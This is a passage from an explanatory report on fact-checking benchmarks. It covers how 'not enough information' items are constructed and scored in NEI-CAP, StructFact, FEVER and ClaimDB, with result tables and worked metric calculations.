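| TabFact | 63,723 | 54,131 | none | 0% | kappa 0.75 |
| INFOTABS | about a third | about a third | about a third | 33% | kappa 0.74 to 0.80 |
| FEVEROUS | 49,115 | 33,669 | 4,242 | 5% | kappa 0.65 |
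| SEM-TAB-FACTS (test set) | 274 | 248 | 131 | 20% | three people agreed on 97 of 102 statements |

The agreement figures aren't strictly comparable. Annotators for FEVER and FEVEROUS had to find the evidence themselves, and the others received it.

### Training on one construction and testing on another

These datasets differ in their claims, topics and annotators as well as in how they construct not-enough-information (NEI) examples, so comparing scores across them can't isolate the effect of the construction method. Qiu and colleagues designed the NEI-CAP testing procedure to vary only that method.

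Each item has the form *x* = (*c*, *E*, *y*, *z*, *g*). As before, *c* is the claim, *E* is the evidence and *y* is the gold label. The new parts are *z*, the method used to construct a not-enough-information (NEI) item, and *g*, a group number used to keep all versions of a claim together in either the training or the test data. The model receives only the claim and the evidence.

The main experiments use SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts, with abstracts of research papers as evidence. Qiu and colleagues built five versions of it. Each version's test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 not-enough-information (NEI) items, and only the evidence for the NEI items changes between versions.

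| Construction | Evidence for the NEI items | What a model may learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed "no evidence" marker | Missing or very short evidence means NEI |
| Random | A passage about something unrelated | A different topic means NEI |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable places in a document that don't decide the claim | Certain positions or sources mean NEI |
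| Near-miss | A passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | Shared words alone aren't support |
| Cited | Text from a paper cited for the claim, without the sentences that decide it | A relevant source alone isn't support |

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model often used for classification, on each version and tested it on all five. The table gives F1 for NEI, averaged over three training runs.

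| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

After placeholder training, the model scores perfectly on placeholders but zero on related evidence that falls short, and zero even on random passages, which are obviously off topic. Qiu and colleagues repeated the placeholder training with five random seeds on each of three models (DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT), and all fifteen runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on the near-miss and cited items. A benchmark that used placeholders for both training and testing would give a perfect NEI score to a model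 that can't recognise insufficient evidence.

The model learned more from random passages, but its score still fell from 0.995 to 0.445 on near misses and to 0.294 on cited passages. Thorne and colleagues saw the same weakness in FEVER, but here the claims were held fixed.

Training on the harder NEI items, near misses and cited passages, carried over better, but the models trained this way did worse on supported and refuted claims. Qiu and colleagues also report macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over the three labels, from which the average for those two labels can be worked out. On matching tests, it was about 0.53 for the model trained on placeholders, 0.46 for the one trained on near misses, and only 0.29 for the one trained on cited passages, although the supported and refuted items were the same each time.

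### Checking the hard items by hand

A passage that shares many words with a claim may support or refute it, in which case the pair isn't a valid not-enough-information (NEI) item. Two annotators checked 250 near-miss and cited candidates and found 27 (10.8%) that weren't valid. The passage supported the claim in 14 of them and refuted it in 13. Without this check, a benchmark would mark correct answers wrong on about one in ten of its hard NEI items.

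The annotators gave the same label to 94.4% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. They agreed much less on why the evidence fell short, for instance whether it was a near miss or only part of what the claim needed (54.9%, kappa 0.36). Of the 223 valid items, 195 counted as hard, and most of the others had evidence on an unrelated topic. The test set contains 54 of the hard items.

| Trained on | Called NEI (correct) | Called supported | Called refuted |
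| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The sample is small, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. After placeholder training, the model got 0 of 54 items right, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.6%, still far below the 69.1% after near-miss training. It also rejected NEI with high confidence, giving it an average probability of only 1.3% on these items. In most of its errors, the model answered that the evidence supports a claim when it doesn't.

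The results seem to differ at first on another set of 114 checked items, where the insufficient evidence comes from the same document as the evidence that settles the claim. The DeBERTa model trained on placeholders found 89.8% of these, and the one trained on position-biased items found all of them.

The length of the evidence probably explains this. The same-document evidence averages 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the hard near-miss and cited evidence averages 217. Calculating from the other averages that Qiu and colleagues report gives about 22 tokens for the position-biased evidence and about 265 for the evidence for supported and refuted claims. A model that learned to answer NEI whenever the evidence is short would do very well on the same-document items and fail on the long ones. SciBERT behaved this way after position-biased training. It correctly answered NEI on all 114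 same-document items, but when the same claims came with the evidence that settles them, it was right only 0.6% of the time. Other models learned something else from the same data. After placeholder training, SciBERT correctly answered NEI on none of the same-document items, and RoBERTa did so on about half.

An item can be easy for a bad reason even after annotators have confirmed that its evidence is insufficient, because a model can still reach the right verdict from the item's length.

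### Mixed training and a larger model

An obvious remedy is to train on several constructions at once, which Qiu and colleagues tried with DeBERTa. After training on a mixture of the three easy constructions (placeholder, random and position-biased), the model identified 17.8% of the 54 hard items. A mixture of near-miss and cited items raised this to 77.0%, and a mixture of all five constructions raised it to 91.5%. Even with all five, NEI F1 was about 0.90 on each easy construction and 0.80 on each hard one. Some of the gain may also have come from a larger training set, since the mixtures combined the separate versions.

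Qiu and colleagues controlled for size in a second experiment. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, before and after further training on 831 examples. The claims and the number of examples stayed the same, and only the evidence for the 294 NEI examples changed.

| Further training | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near-miss and cited | Recall on the 54 hard items | F1 for refuted |
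| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Placeholder only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| All five | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

The untrained model did well on hard items partly because it often answered "not enough information" (NEI). It chose NEI for 45.3% of the items in the five test sets, although only 34.5% have that label, and it missed many refuted claims. Training it on a few hundred placeholder examples then removed nearly all of its ability to recognise related but insufficient evidence. Adapting a general chat model with convenient training data can therefore make it worse at fact-checking, even as its score on similar data becomes perfect.

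When the number of examples was fixed, training on all five constructions no longer beat training on only the two hard ones, except on placeholders and refuted claims. This fits the suspicion that DeBERTa's five-way mixture had benefited from having more examples.

Qiu and colleagues had also planned to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but dropped it because its verdicts changed too much with the order in which the prompt listed the labels. The evidence for the collapse in a chat model therefore comes from one model and one dataset.

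The collapse in smaller models is better supported. It recurred on a subset of FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. For HoVer, Qiu and colleagues removed one of the necessary facts. A model trained on placeholders still gave "supported" a probability of 98% for one such claim, that Brett Herron's team plays in two named rugby competitions. Nobody checked the HoVer items by hand, so some may not be true NEI cases, but such items are unlikely to explain a score of exactly zero on the whole set.

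Qiu and colleagues conclude that a single NEI score isn't enough, and recommend reporting:

- how each NEI item came about
- how the evidence differs between labels and constructions in surface features such as length and shared words
- which hard items people have checked, with margins of error for small sets
- the NEI score for each construction, including the worst, next to the overall score
- how often the model calls an NEI item supported or refuted
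- which model they tested and how they trained it.

SEM-TAB-FACTS would fail on the first point because its organisers don't explain where the unknown statements came from. Qiu and colleagues suggest that tests include at least one easy construction as a control and one related, hand-checked construction to measure the skill. The constructions should also match the gaps a system will encounter in use. For example, a model that reads search results will mostly encounter related passages that lack the needed information, and rarely an empty field.

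### Near misses in a table

NEI-CAP tested only text. For a table, placeholder evidence would be an empty grid, and random evidence would be a table on an unrelated topic, such as the boiling points of metals. Near misses take more thought, because a table can match a claim in one dimension but not the other. Suppose the capacity column in the football table is headed "Stadium capacity (2015)".

| Type of near miss | Claim | What is missing | Tempting mistake |
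| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right row, missing column | Northgate Town's average crowd is above 15,000. | Attendance figures | The capacity, 18,500, is above 15,000, so "supported" |
| Right column, wrong year | Harbour Athletic's stadium held 31,000 people in 2025. | The capacity in 2025 | The number matches, so "supported" |
| Right column, missing row | Seaford Albion dates from before 1900. | The club | It isn't in the table, so "refuted" |
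| Right row and column, blank cell | Millfield's stadium held more than 20,000 people in 2015. | The value | The other big clubs pass 20,000, so "supported" |

The missed "Factor 8" statement in SEM-TAB-FACTS is a real case of a missing column. The competitors' systems also labelled most of the unknown statements as supported, as DeBERTa did with hard items after placeholder training. This is some evidence that the same kind of error occurs with tables, though it doesn't come from an experiment that changed only how the not-enough-information examples were constructed.

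One advantage of tables over text is that a program can fill a blank cell with different values and label the claim "not enough information" only if the verdict changes. This would catch many of the claims that are still refuted after a cell is deleted.

Someone still has to decide which values the check should treat as possible. If the first claim in the table were "Northgate Town's average crowd is above 20,000", a program that allowed any number in the missing attendance column would label it "not enough information". But the stadium holds 18,500 people, so the claim is refuted.

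## How three-way verdicts are scored

Researchers have to reduce thousands of verdicts to a few numbers. The choice of formula matters most for not-enough-information (NEI), which is often the rarest label. StructFact is a good worked example because Huang and colleagues published the full counts for one small model, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### From counts to scores

In the table below, rows show the gold labels and columns show the model's verdicts. The model received the structured data with every question, but no worked examples or request to reason step by step.

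| Gold label | Answered supported | Answered refuted | Answered NEI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 3,954 | 1,904 | 785 | 6,643 |
| Refuted | 1,261 | 4,706 | 444 | 6,411 |
| NEI | 126 | 156 | 71 | 353 |
| Total | 5,341 | 6,766 | 1,300 | 13,407 |

For each label, let *n* be the number of questions with that gold label, *m* the number of times the model gave that verdict, and *t* the number of times that verdict was correct. Recall is then *t* / *n*, precision is *t* / *m*, and F1 simplifies to 2*t* / (*n* + *m*).

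| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 3,954 / 6,643 = 59.5% | 3,954 / 5,341 = 74.0% | 66.0% |
| Refuted | 4,706 / 6,411 = 73.4% | 4,706 / 6,766 = 69.6% | 71.4% |
| NEI | 71 / 353 = 20.1% | 71 / 1,300 = 5.5% | 8.6% |

There are four common ways to combine these into one score. *N* is the total number of questions, 13,407.

| Score | Formula | Calculation | Result |
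| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Sum of *t*, divided by *N* | 8,731 / 13,407 | 65.1% |
| Weighted F1 | Sum of (*n* / *N*) × F1 | 0.4955 × 66.0 + 0.4782 × 71.4 + 0.0263 × 8.6 | 67.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the three recalls | (59.5 + 73.4 + 20.1) / 3 | 51.0% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the three F1 scores | (66.0 + 71.4 + 8.6) / 3 | 48.7% |

Huang and colleagues mainly report accuracy (65.12) and weighted F1 (67.08), and both figures match the counts. The balanced accuracy (47.0) and macro-F1 (44.9) in their appendix don't match. Charts in the same appendix cover only 2,019 arithmetic questions, not 2,742, so those two figures may be left over from the smaller 2024 version of the benchmark.

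The four results differ mainly because the metrics give different weight to the not-enough-information (NEI) label. In accuracy and weighted F1, NEI counts for 2.6%, its share of the questions. In the other two, it counts for a third. If the model's F1 for NEI rose from 8.6% to 100% and nothing else changed, weighted F1 would rise by 2.4 points and macro-F1 by 30.5.

Weighted F1 gives rare labels less weight than common ones, though its name may suggest that it corrects for their rarity. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) compares it with accuracy and questions why anyone would prefer it, since accuracy is easier to interpret.

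Weighted F1 can even overstate the performance of a model that overuses NEI. GPT-4o-mini answered NEI on 1,229 questions whose gold label is supported or refuted. Those errors lower the recall of these two common labels but don't affect their precision. They also lower the precision of NEI, but that label has almost no weight in the average. Accuracy equals the weighted average of the three recalls, so it reflects the errors in full, which is why weighted F1 is two points higher than accuracy here.

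### The ten models on StructFact

The two scores differ for all ten models that Huang and colleagues tested. They averaged three runs with the answer options in different orders, because models tend to favour "yes". The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Accuracy, step by step | Weighted F1, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
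| GPT-4o-mini | 65.1 | 67.1 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.6 | 58.2 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.8 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| GLM-4 9B Chat | 56.2 | 59.0 | 48.4 | 57.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 47.6 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 46.7 | 52.4 | 43.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42.7 | 49.6 | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2 7B (base) | 29.9 | 37.7 | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 28.4 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 35.0 |
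| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 22.8 | 26.4 | 43.7 | 49.6 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct ranks second on accuracy but fourth on weighted F1. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by two points and raised its weighted F1 by one, so whether reasoning helped depends on the metric. One would expect this pattern if reasoning led the model to answer NEI more often, but Huang and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to check.

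Huang and colleagues compare the weakest models with random guessing, which gets 33.3%. A program that always answers "supported" would set a higher bar, with 49.5% accuracy on these questions. Six of the ten models fall below that with the plain prompt. On weighted F1, the same program gets 32.8%, and eight models beat it comfortably.

GPT-4o-mini was most accurate on tasks involving complex layouts and missing values (71.9%) and least accurate on those involving geography and time (59.9%). Performance on questions that combine facts from several places dropped when they needed more than five steps.

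### Scoring well without ever answering NEI

A model that got every supported and refuted question in StructFact right but never answered "not enough information" (NEI) would be correct on 13,054 of 13,407 questions, an accuracy of 97.4%. Its weighted F1 would be about 96%. Its lower balanced accuracy (66.7%) and macro-F1 (about 66%) would reveal a problem, and its NEI recall of zero would identify the class it was failing on.

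A weaker model can also get more verdicts right by never using the not-enough-information (NEI) label. Replacing each of GPT-4o-mini's 1,300 NEI verdicts with a random choice of "supported" or "refuted" would lose the 71 correct ones but make about half of the 1,229 wrong ones correct.

| Score | As published | NEI verdicts replaced by coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 69.2% |
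| Balanced accuracy | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| NEI recall | 20.1% | 0% |

Tuning a system for accuracy on this benchmark would discourage it from answering "not enough information", which would make it worse at identifying claims that the data can neither support nor refute.

### How label shares drive precision

GPT-4o-mini's precision on not-enough-information (NEI) verdicts was 5.5%, meaning that about 18 out of 19 of its NEI verdicts didn't match the gold label. Much of this low precision comes from the mix of questions.

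Look instead at how often the model answered NEI within each row of the first table. It did so on 11.8% of supported questions, 6.9% of refuted ones and 20.1% of NEI ones. Those rates describe the model's behaviour on each kind of question, and they needn't change if the mix does. On a test with equal numbers of the three labels, the same rates would give

NEI precision = 20.1 / (20.1 + 11.8 + 6.9) = 51.8%

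If the test had equal shares of each verdict, the same model behaviour would give an NEI precision of 51.8% instead of 5.5%. NEI recall would stay at 20.1%, so F1 for NEI would rise from 8.6% to 29.0%. Accuracy would drop to 51.0%, because it equals balanced accuracy when the shares are equal. Weighted F1 would also equal macro-F1, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* points out, and both would be 48.0%.

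More generally, if a share *s* of the questions are NEI, the model finds a fraction *r* of them, and it wrongly answers NEI on a fraction *f* of the rest, then

NEI precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

On StructFact, *s* is 0.026 and *f* is 0.094. Even if GPT-4o-mini had found every NEI question (*r* = 1), its precision would have been only 22%, because 1,229 false alarms would still outnumber 353 correct verdicts. If it had given its NEI verdicts at random, precision would have been 2.6%. The model did better than chance, as it was about twice as likely to answer NEI when the gold label was NEI as when it was not. That is still weak, but the labels may explain part of this weakness, since some of StructFact's gold labels depend on outside knowledge and others don't.

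The balanced figure also depends on the mix of claims, and shows how far to trust an NEI verdict when a third of them are unanswerable. Someone who plans to use a model on company records should estimate the share of questions those records can't answer and put that into the formula.

### Giving NEI as a verdict and declining to answer

A model's score on StructFact depends on whether its "Not sure enough" answers count as not-enough-information (NEI) verdicts, which can be wrong, or as abstentions, which are left out of the score. GPT-4o-mini gave 1,300 of these answers. If they count as verdicts, 1,229 of them are wrong, and the model is right on 65.1% of all questions. If they count as abstentions, the model answered 12,107 questions and got 8,660 (71.5%) right.

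A third kind of non-answer came from the base models in StructFact, which have had no training to follow instructions and often produced something other than the letters A, B or C. Huang and colleagues counted these outputs as missed cases of the gold label. This lowers recall but not any label's precision, so it lowers F1 less than a wrong verdict would.

A test that allows abstention needs a rule for paying it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that thinks its best answer has a probability *p* of being correct can expect

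*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

from giving it. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranged, *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so the model should answer only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Penalty *c* | Answer only if confidence is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (always answer) |
| 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

When *c* = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, abstaining never scores higher than guessing. Blind guessing among three equally likely verdicts scores zero on average when *c* = 0.5.

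Kalai and colleagues propose this scheme as a remedy for guessing. They first choose a confidence threshold *t*, then set the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*), which is the same rule. (For a threshold of 0.75 they state a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the threshold. Without it, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on a number that neither was given. When the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every setting. Researchers can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises.

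The rule applies to all three verdicts, including NEI. Suppose a model assigns 55% probability to supported, 5% to refuted and 40% to NEI. With *c* = 1 it should answer "supported", for an expected 0.10 points. With *c* = 9 the same answer would lose 3.5 points on average, so the model should abstain. It should not answer NEI as a way of abstaining, because that verdict has a 60% chance of being wrong. A model that is 95% sure the table lacks the figure should answer NEI under either penalty.

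Whether a real model could follow the rule depends on how well its confidence tracks its errors. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's confidence by the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. This probability was markedly lower for wrong yes and no answers than for right ones, so a threshold would filter out more errors than correct answers. But it was low for NEI answers whether they were right or wrong, so a threshold would discard correct and incorrect NEI verdicts together.

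Different mistakes can carry different penalties. Calling a claim "supported" when the data doesn't settle it may do more harm than answering "not enough information" for a supported claim. Some tests on hospital databases use a reliability score with a separate penalty for answers the model should not have given.

### A decision rule that erased the third verdict

Many fact-checking systems are pipelines in which one program finds evidence, another judges it and a fixed rule turns the judgements into a verdict. The rule alone can determine the not-enough-information (NEI) score, as it did in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026). The study tested 2,035 scientific claims, of which 858 were supported, 152 were contradicted and 1,025 lacked enough evidence in their source.

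For each claim, a search program picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. A version of DeBERTa trained to recognise entailment then read them one at a time, and gave each a probability of entailing the claim, contradicting it or being neutral. The rule for combining the five judgements had three steps:

1. Multiply each sentence's entailment probability by its relevance and add up the results. Do the same for contradiction.
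2. Divide each total by the sum of the two, so that the two shares add up to 1.
3. Answer "support" if the entailment share is at least 0.52, "contradict" if the contradiction share is at least 0.52, and NEI otherwise.

This rule doesn't use the neutral probability. Because the shares add up to 1, the system can answer NEI only when the entailment share falls between 0.48 and 0.52, which means the evidence for and against the claim is almost exactly tied. There is no particular reason to expect a near tie when the evidence doesn't address the claim.

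The rule discards DeBERTa's neutral probability, which is high when the sentences are uninformative about the claim, and uses entailment's share of what remains. In one case, neutral made up 97% of the weighted total. The remaining 3% split roughly 1.7 to 1.3 in favour of entailment, a share of 0.551, so the system answered "support". Of the 1,025 NEI claims, the system labelled 447 "support" and 531 "contradict", for a total of 978 errors. In 61.5% of those errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral.

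Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left neutral out because, if one sentence proves a claim and the other four are irrelevant, the four neutral readings would outweigh the useful one. They also tried a rule that avoids this problem and can still answer NEI. It takes the highest entailment and the highest contradiction probability among the five sentences, and answers NEI if neither reaches a threshold. They rejected this rule because it did worse on the 166 claims used for tuning (a macro-F1 of 0.645 over two labels, against 0.724). None of those claims was NEI, so every NEI answer counted as an error, and the tuning could only favour a rule that avoided the label.

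Three general language models read the same sentences and gave their own verdicts.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | NEI recall | NEI precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always NEI | 50.4% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa with the rule above | 37.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

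The sentences themselves were therefore enough to recognise most NEI claims. The high recalls may partly reflect a difference in style, because all the NEI claims came from one dataset and all the contradicted ones from another. Macro-F1 is also useful here because Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have nearly equal accuracy, even though Llama 3.1 found only 39% of the contradicted claims and Qwen3 found 80%.

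Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues then combined DeBERTa with a language model. The system gave their shared verdict when they agreed and answered "not enough information" (NEI) when they disagreed. The researchers call this abstaining, but they scored it as a verdict. With Qwen3, the combined system answered NEI on 71.8% of claims, and macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74. It corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong answers but changed 133 of its correct answers to NEI.

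Disagreement between two models is a sign of uncertainty and a reason to abstain, but it is poor evidence that the source lacks the information needed to judge the claim. Qwen3 and DeBERTa agreed on 30.8% of claims and were right on 91.2% of those, so one can calculate the score they would have received under the penalty rule by abstaining on the rest.

| System (average points per claim) | *c* = 1 | *c* = 9 |
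| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 alone | 0.62 | −0.92 |
| NEI when the two disagree | 0.50 | −1.52 |
| Abstain when the two disagree | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If the penalty for errors is low, Qwen3 alone is the best choice. If the penalty for an error is nine times the credit for a correct answer, abstaining on disagreement is the only one of the three strategies that scores better than never answering. Answering "not enough information" on disagreement is worse than Qwen3 alone at both penalties.

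### Scoring the verdict and the evidence together

Unlike the scores described so far, FEVER's main score depends on the evidence a system returns as well as its verdict. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition that made this score well known. A supported or refuted verdict earns a point only if it is correct and the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county needs one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another identifying the county as the most populous. A system that answers "supported" but returns only the first sentence earns no point.

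Returning extra sentences as evidence does not lower a system's score, up to a limit of five, according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). The team that came second in the competition often found complete evidence, but only 22% of the sentences it returned were relevant.

The requirement lowers teams' scores and can change their ranking. The winning team had 68.2% of verdicts right and a FEVER score of 64.2%. Another team had 57.3% of verdicts right but a FEVER score of only 22.9%, while a team with 54.2% of verdicts right had a FEVER score of 40.8%.

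For not-enough-information (NEI) claims, a correct verdict scores a point without any evidence. This is understandable, since there is no sentence to return when nothing settles the claim, but it makes NEI points the easiest to get. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that answered NEI every time would score 33.3%. Eight of the 23 teams scored less than that. The original baseline by Thorne and colleagues also scored less, at 31.9%, although 50.9% of its verdicts were correct.

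The score also gives a system a reason to answer NEI when it estimates that another verdict is more likely. Suppose a system assigns a claim a 60% probability of being supported and a 30% probability of being NEI, and has a 40% chance of having found complete evidence if the claim is supported. Answering "supported" earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 points on average, while answering NEI earns 0.30.

The gold labels also contain errors. After the competition, volunteers re-checked 618 claims that systems had got wrong, using the evidence those systems had found. They found 87 claims labelled NEI that were actually supported or refuted, but only 3 wrong labels among the claims marked supported or refuted. The sample favoured claims that many systems had missed, so the error rate over the whole test set is surely lower. It still makes sense that most of the errors were in NEI labels, because one overlooked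 sentence is enough to make an NEI label wrong.

When the evidence is a single table, information is less likely to be overlooked, and a test could give credit for an NEI verdict only if the model also correctly named the missing cell or column, such as the capacity of Millfield's stadium. This would distinguish a model that had found the gap from one that was merely unsure.

### What to publish with a score

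The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts itself, for every model. Nearly everything calculated here about GPT-4o-mini came from nine numbers, and nobody can do the same for the other nine models from their accuracy and weighted F1. Beyond that, a score report should give:

- NEI recall, next to how often the model answers NEI on the other items (20.1% and 9.4% for GPT-4o-mini). NEI precision belongs there too, but only with the share of NEI items in the test.
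- The scores of programs that always give the same verdict.
- Separate counts of NEI verdicts, abstentions and unusable outputs, along with any penalty for errors and whether the prompt mentioned it.
- For a pipeline, the rule that produces the verdict, and whether the data used to tune it contained any NEI items.
- Whether the score requires evidence, and for which labels.
- A margin of error for NEI. With 353 items, GPT-4o-mini's recall of 20.1% could plausibly be anything from 16% to 25%. StructFact's questions on complex layouts and missing values include only 24 NEI items, so a single verdict there moves recall by four points.

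## Checking claims against databases too large to read

The tables discussed so far fit into a prompt, so a model could read all the evidence before giving a verdict. Many real claims depend on far more data. ClaimDB, which Theologitis and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, pairs each claim with one of 80 real databases on subjects such as schools, crime, health and sport. On average, a claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, which would take about 110 million tokens to write out as text. The largest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that Theologitis and colleagues cite is 2 million tokens. Large databases raise these averages because they supply more of the claims, but more than half of the 80 are too large for a model to read in full.

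When a database is too large to read, a model has to query it, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases. To find the five Californian cities with the fewest school pupils, it can write a query that adds up enrolment by city, sorts the totals and returns the five lowest. The database software goes through the records, so the model sees only five rows.

A not-enough-information verdict is harder to justify when the database is too large to read. Anyone looking at the football table can see that it has no attendance column, but a model querying a large database gets only what its queries return. An empty result may mean either that the database lacks the fact or that the query searched the wrong part of it.

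### Turning query answers into claims

ClaimDB grew out of BIRD, a collection of about 11,000 questions that human annotators had matched with SQL queries. Theologitis and colleagues built the claims in three steps:

1. They kept queries that combine many records, for instance by sorting, averaging or joining at least three tables. They dropped simple lookups and queries that return more than ten rows, which left about 6,500.
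2. They ran each query on its database to get the correct answer.
3. They gave the question and answer to GPT-5 and asked for claims that agree with the answer, claims that conflict with it, and claims that neither the answer nor the database can settle. For the last group, GPT-5 also received the database's schema, the list of its tables and columns.

One question is which Californian cities have the lowest enrolment in grades 1 to 12. The claims GPT-5 wrote from the answer to it are roughly as follows.

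| Gold label | Claim, in shortened form |
| --- | --- |
| Supported | Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom have California's lowest K-12 enrolments. |
| Refuted | The three lowest are Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler. |
| NEI, outside the schema | Most families in Hyampom teach their children at home. |
| NEI, counterfactual | With a new campus in 2020, Pinecrest would have left the bottom five. |
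| NEI, subjective | Emigrant Gap offers the most nurturing place to learn. |

Even the supported claim is slightly imprecise. K-12 normally includes kindergarten, which the question leaves out, so the claim follows only if the database's notes treat K-12 and the question's grade range as the same.

The home-schooling claim is NEI because the database has no information on home schooling. The other two claims are NEI because no set of school records could establish what would have happened to Pinecrest or which town is the most nurturing.

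### Three model judges and a similarity filter

GPT-5 wrote more than 60,000 claims, too many for people to check, so Theologitis and colleagues used three smaller models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI as judges. They left out OpenAI's models because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges received the question, the correct answer and the claim, and decided whether the label was right and whether the claim made sense on its own. For not-enough-information claims, they also received the schema and checked that the claim was of the stated kind and didn't reveal technical details such as column names.

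The panel discarded a claim if any judge objected, and the judges had instructions to object when unsure. This removed about 14% of the claims and left 53,368.

To test the panel, the researchers checked 150 claims themselves and found four with problems. The panel had rejected all four, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 40%. None of the 150 claims had a wrong verdict label, yet the judges objected to the label of 5.6% of all claims, so many of their objections were probably mistaken. Losing valid claims matters little in a benchmark this large, though the panel may have removed some of the most interesting NEI claims, because a claim that almost seems decidable would make a cautious judge unsure.

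Many not-enough-information (NEI) claims had so little to do with the data that a model could dismiss them at once. Theologitis and colleagues therefore went on to use an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, to measure how close in meaning each claim was to the question and answer behind it. For a database of Chicago crimes, the claim that a police commander has a law degree from an Illinois university scored 0.798, in the lowest quarter. The claim that crimes in the Central district disproportionately involve tourists scored 0.869, in the top quarter. A model would have to check the schema for information on victims before it could label the tourist claim NEI.

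For the test, they drew outside-the-schema and counterfactual claims only from the top quarter. This resembles NEI-CAP's choice of near misses over random passages, but they don't report how much harder it made the test.

The public test has about 1,000 claims, with equal numbers supported, refuted and NEI. The NEI claims are split equally among three kinds, with about 111 of each. A second test of the same size has hidden labels. The researchers gave each model a single tool, which runs any SQL query on the database, and told it to start by looking up the schema. A model that made more than 20 tool calls failed the run.

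### Two opposite errors

Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models, mostly small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. More than half of the models judged less than 55% of claims correctly. The last column below, calculated from each model's recall and precision, gives the share of supported and refuted claims that the model wrongly labeled NEI.

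| Model | Accuracy | NEI recall | NEI precision | Settled claims called NEI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74.0% | 0.86 | 0.68 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 66.7% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 45% |
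| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 0.94 | 0.45 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 41.6% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 79% |

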